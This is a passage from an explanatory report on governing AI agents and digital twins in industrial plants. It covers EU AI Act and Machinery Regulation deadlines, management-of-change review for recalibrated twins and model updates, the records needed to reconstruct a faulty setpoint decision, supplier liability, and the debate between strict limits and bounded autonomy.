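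| Rules | Date | What they cover |
|---|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation | From 20 January 2027 | New machines and their safety components, including software |
| AI Act, critical infrastructure | From 2 December 2027 | AI safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, in road traffic and in critical digital infrastructure |
| AI Act, regulated products | From 2 August 2028 | AI safety components in products such as lifts and pressure equipment |
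| AI requirements added to the Machinery Regulation | By 2 August 2028 | High-risk AI in machines |

A twin or an agent falls under the high-risk rules mainly if it is a safety component. The July law defines this as a component meant to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or one whose failure would endanger them. Software used only to optimise performance doesn't count unless its failure would endanger health and safety, so a supplier can't avoid the rules just by calling an agent an optimiser.

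Chemical plants aren't on the critical infrastructure list, so an agent on the heated tank probably wouldn't be high-risk unless it was a safety component of pressure equipment or another regulated product. In a district heating network, an agent that chose the cheapest fuel normally wouldn't be high-risk either, but a twin could be if its pressure estimate was used to stop a pump before a pipe burst.

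For infrastructure, the European Commission's draft guidelines also limit coverage to companies that a government has designated as "critical entities", according to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*. The same agent could therefore be high-risk at one water company and not at another. The *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) date from May, before the July law, and aren't binding.

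The examples in the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* are hard to reconcile. The document classes an AI pressure sensor for drinking water as high-risk, but not a maintenance tool for gas pipelines, partly because the existing safety systems work independently of the tool. Software that detects anomalies to support decisions about grid stability is high-risk, but software that flags anomalies for a grid operator to check is not. A system that forecasts grid imbalances is not high-risk either, although the Commission accepts that a malfunction could affect grid stability.

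Systems already in use may never have to meet the duties. The AI Act will apply to a high-risk system sold before the relevant date only if its design later changes significantly, but systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* explains that the exemption covers a whole type and model, so a supplier can keep selling new units of an unchanged design. In Soares's *EU’s AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (2026), the Green politician Sergey Lagodinsky calls this a "loophole" that encourages companies to launch risky systems early. The exemption also gives companies a reason to avoid improving existing systems.

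The July law took machines out of most of the AI Act to avoid overlapping rules, and the Commission now has to write equivalent AI requirements into the Machinery Regulation, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023). That regulation replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027 with no transition period, according to TÜV NORD's *Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*. It applies to equipment with moving parts, such as a robot or a packing line, so it covers the pump on a tank with a steam coil but not the tank itself.

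The Machinery Regulation already prohibits control systems with "self-evolving" behaviour from making a machine act beyond its defined task and movement space, and it requires that people be able to correct the machine at all times. Machine-learning software with self-evolving behaviour also needs an outside assessment if it has a safety function.

A factory that makes a "substantial modification" to a machine it already owns becomes the machine's legal manufacturer and has to repeat the safety assessment and CE marking, as Cyprus's labour inspectorate explains in Politis' *Από αρχές 2027 σε εφαρμογή ο νέος Κανονισμός ΕΕ για τα μηχανήματα*. The modification can be digital. If a factory connects an agent that lets a robot move faster than its maker planned, and the robot then needs new guards, the factory has probably made a substantial modification.

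### Is a recalibrated twin a change?

In 1974, a chemical plant at Flixborough in England exploded and killed 28 people. Staff had removed a cracked reactor and bridged the gap with a temporary pipe that nobody had properly designed. Process-safety law now requires companies to review such modifications before making them, a practice called management of change.

The US version is part of the process safety management standard, which the workplace regulator OSHA issued in 1992 for sites with large amounts of hazardous chemicals. Before a company changes its chemicals, technology, equipment or procedures, it must consider the technical basis for the change, its effect on safety, any new operating instructions, how long it will last and who must authorise it. The company must also inform and train affected staff before the change takes effect. Replacing a part with an equivalent one is exempt.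 The EU's Seveso III Directive likewise requires major-hazard sites to have procedures for planning modifications.

Both laws predate today's agents, but their logic still applies. OSHA's non-binding notes to the standard include "computer program revisions" among equipment changes, so a new version of an agent that controls a hazardous process should go through review. But operators don't need a review each time they move a setpoint within approved limits, and an agent shouldn't either.

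A self-recalibrating twin falls between these cases. If it adjusts the performance of the tank's steam coil every hour, it makes 8,760 changes a year, too many for anyone to review. Engineers can instead approve the recalibration procedure once, with limits on how far and how fast each parameter may move. Similarly, under the AI Act, changes to a high-risk system that keeps learning don't count as substantial modifications if the provider planned and documented them in the original assessment.

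| Change on the heated tank | Sensible treatment |
|---|---|
| The agent moves the setpoint from 70 to 75 °C, within an approved limit of 76 °C | Normal operation |
| The company raises the limit to 78 °C | Full review |
| The twin lowers the coil's performance by 0.1% in a week | Record it |
| The twin lowers the coil's performance by 5% overnight | Stop using the twin for control and check the instruments |
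| Engineers add a missing reaction to the twin | Full review, because the agent may choose different settings |
| A supplier updates the agent's language model or its instructions | Full review, with tests of the agent and twin together |

The change in the last row is easy to miss if the language model runs on a supplier's servers, because the supplier may update the model without any work at the plant. The contract should fix the model version and give the plant time to test the next one. Van Schalkwyk and Whiteley would put new models and prompt templates through management of change, and wouldn't let designers approve their own agents for production.

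Their list omits recalibration of the twin, though. They also let an AI engineer and the operations manager approve a new model without the safety manager, who has to sign only when the agent gains authority or its rules change in a major way. A new model can behave quite differently under the same rules, so the safety manager should sign off on new models too.

### Reconstructing a decision

Suppose the tank's main thermometer reads 3 °C low, an agent raises the setpoint to 78 °C and the product spoils. An investigator would need at least the following records.

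| Record | Example |
|---|---|
| Versions of the twin, agent and rules | Twin 4.2, with the coil at 98% of its design performance |
| Raw inputs, with times | 14:00: main thermometer 70.0 °C, second thermometer 73.1 °C |
| Prediction and its uncertainty | 78 °C after two hours, give or take 1 °C |
| Alternatives | 72 and 75 °C, both with lower predicted profit |
| Checks and approval | Passed in the twin; an operator approved it after four seconds |
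| Command | 14:01: setpoint changed to 78 °C |
| Actual response | 16:00: main thermometer 78.0 °C, second thermometer 81.1 °C |

These records point to the thermometer as the cause. They also show that a second instrument gave a different reading before the decision, and that the operator could hardly have checked it in four seconds. If the company had kept only the twin's combined estimate, the prediction would look perfect.

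CISA and ASD's ACSC advise companies to log an AI system's inputs and outputs under an identity separate from those of ordinary users and machines. Van Schalkwyk and Whiteley go further and ask for an "incident replay package", a full copy of the plant's state that lets investigators rerun the decision. Because a language model's answers can vary, the company also has to keep the exact prompt, the original output and any written reasoning.

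Limited storage is rarely a good reason for not keeping a log of instrument readings. A hundred instruments read every ten seconds produce 864,000 readings a day, or about 5 gigabytes a year at 16 bytes each. The company should store the log where the agent can't alter it.

Deciding how long to keep the records is harder. The AI Act will require at least six months of logs for high-risk systems. The Machinery Regulation requires one year of data on the safety decisions of self-evolving systems and five years of records on safety software versions. An agent that runs a pipe slightly too hot might corrode it over ten years, so a plant may want to keep at least its hourly data and version history for as long as the equipment lasts.

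### Who is responsible

The company that runs the plant has the main legal duty to run it safely, and buying an agent doesn't transfer that duty to the supplier. The company also controls the things that most often change, such as maintenance, instruments and operating limits. Its suppliers have narrower responsibilities, and which of these matters most depends on the cause of the failure.

The plant operator would be mainly at fault for the spoiled batch if it had skipped the thermometer's calibration. The twin's supplier would be at fault if it had sold the twin for use up to 80 °C but validated it only to 72 °C. If the supplier had stated the lower limit and the operator had ignored it, the operator would be at fault instead. If the agent's supplier had promised that its software would use both thermometers, it would have to explain why the software ignored the second. The developer of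 the underlying language model would be the least directly involved, but might share the blame if it had changed the model without giving the agreed notice.

Each supplier can meet its own contract while the combined system fails, for instance because the agent acts faster than the twin updates. One party therefore has to be responsible for testing the agent and the twin together. This could be the engineering firm that connects them, but if no contract names anyone, the job falls to the company that runs the plant.

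The plant can't take on this responsibility without information from its suppliers. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend contracts that require suppliers to disclose which AI components a product contains, where its models run and any sign that the AI can give improper advice. A supplier that learns of a fault at one site would then have to warn the others. The plant should also be able to switch off AI features itself.

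EU law requires suppliers of models and tools for high-risk AI systems to agree in writing to give the system's provider the information and technical access it needs, but it exempts most free, open-source tools. A company that turns an ordinary AI system into a high-risk one becomes its legal provider. If a water company bought a planning assistant and used it to decide when to shut a valve before a pipe burst, it could take on the provider's duties. The original supplier would then have to hand over documents and describe known failures. But a supplier can avoid this obligation by clearly stating beforehand that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system, and many developers of general-purpose models have a reason to do so.

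The EU's 2024 directive on product liability counts software as a product, so a worker injured by a defective agent could claim compensation from its maker. The directive doesn't cover damage to property used only for business, so compensation for a spoiled batch would depend mostly on the contracts. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to bring the directive into national law.

### Strict limits or bounded autonomy

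Supporters of strict limits would keep agents in advisory mode, except in a few narrow and well-tested tasks. They can point out that nobody has measured how often industrial agents fail, that an agent and its checker may miss the same error because both rely on the same twin, and that the law still has large gaps. If an agent only advises, a company that has misjudged its twin still has a chance to discover the error before it affects the plant.

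Van Schalkwyk and Whiteley argue for bounded autonomy, in which an agent acts alone within fixed limits and hands control back outside them. They say that safety comes from careful limits on autonomy, and that quarterly audits are too slow to govern software that acts every minute. The years of operation at ENEOS partly support their view. So do the experiments in which people accepted wrong advice, because an approval adds little safety when nobody has time to consider it.

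Both sides want a fallback that doesn't use AI, a check outside the agent, and conventional systems for emergencies. They disagree about routine changes within an approved range. The risk of those changes depends largely on where the range comes from. If engineers set it from trials on the real plant, and separate instruments enforce it, an error in the twin can do only limited damage. If the range comes from the twin, the same error may make both the limits and the agent wrong in the same place.

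Van Schalkwyk and Whiteley hope that insurers will eventually cover agents that pass independent verification, with premiums that depend on how well a plant complies. They call this "bonded autonomy". With its own money at stake, an insurer would have good reason to examine the twin closely. But to set a fair premium, it would need data on failures, which companies have rarely published.
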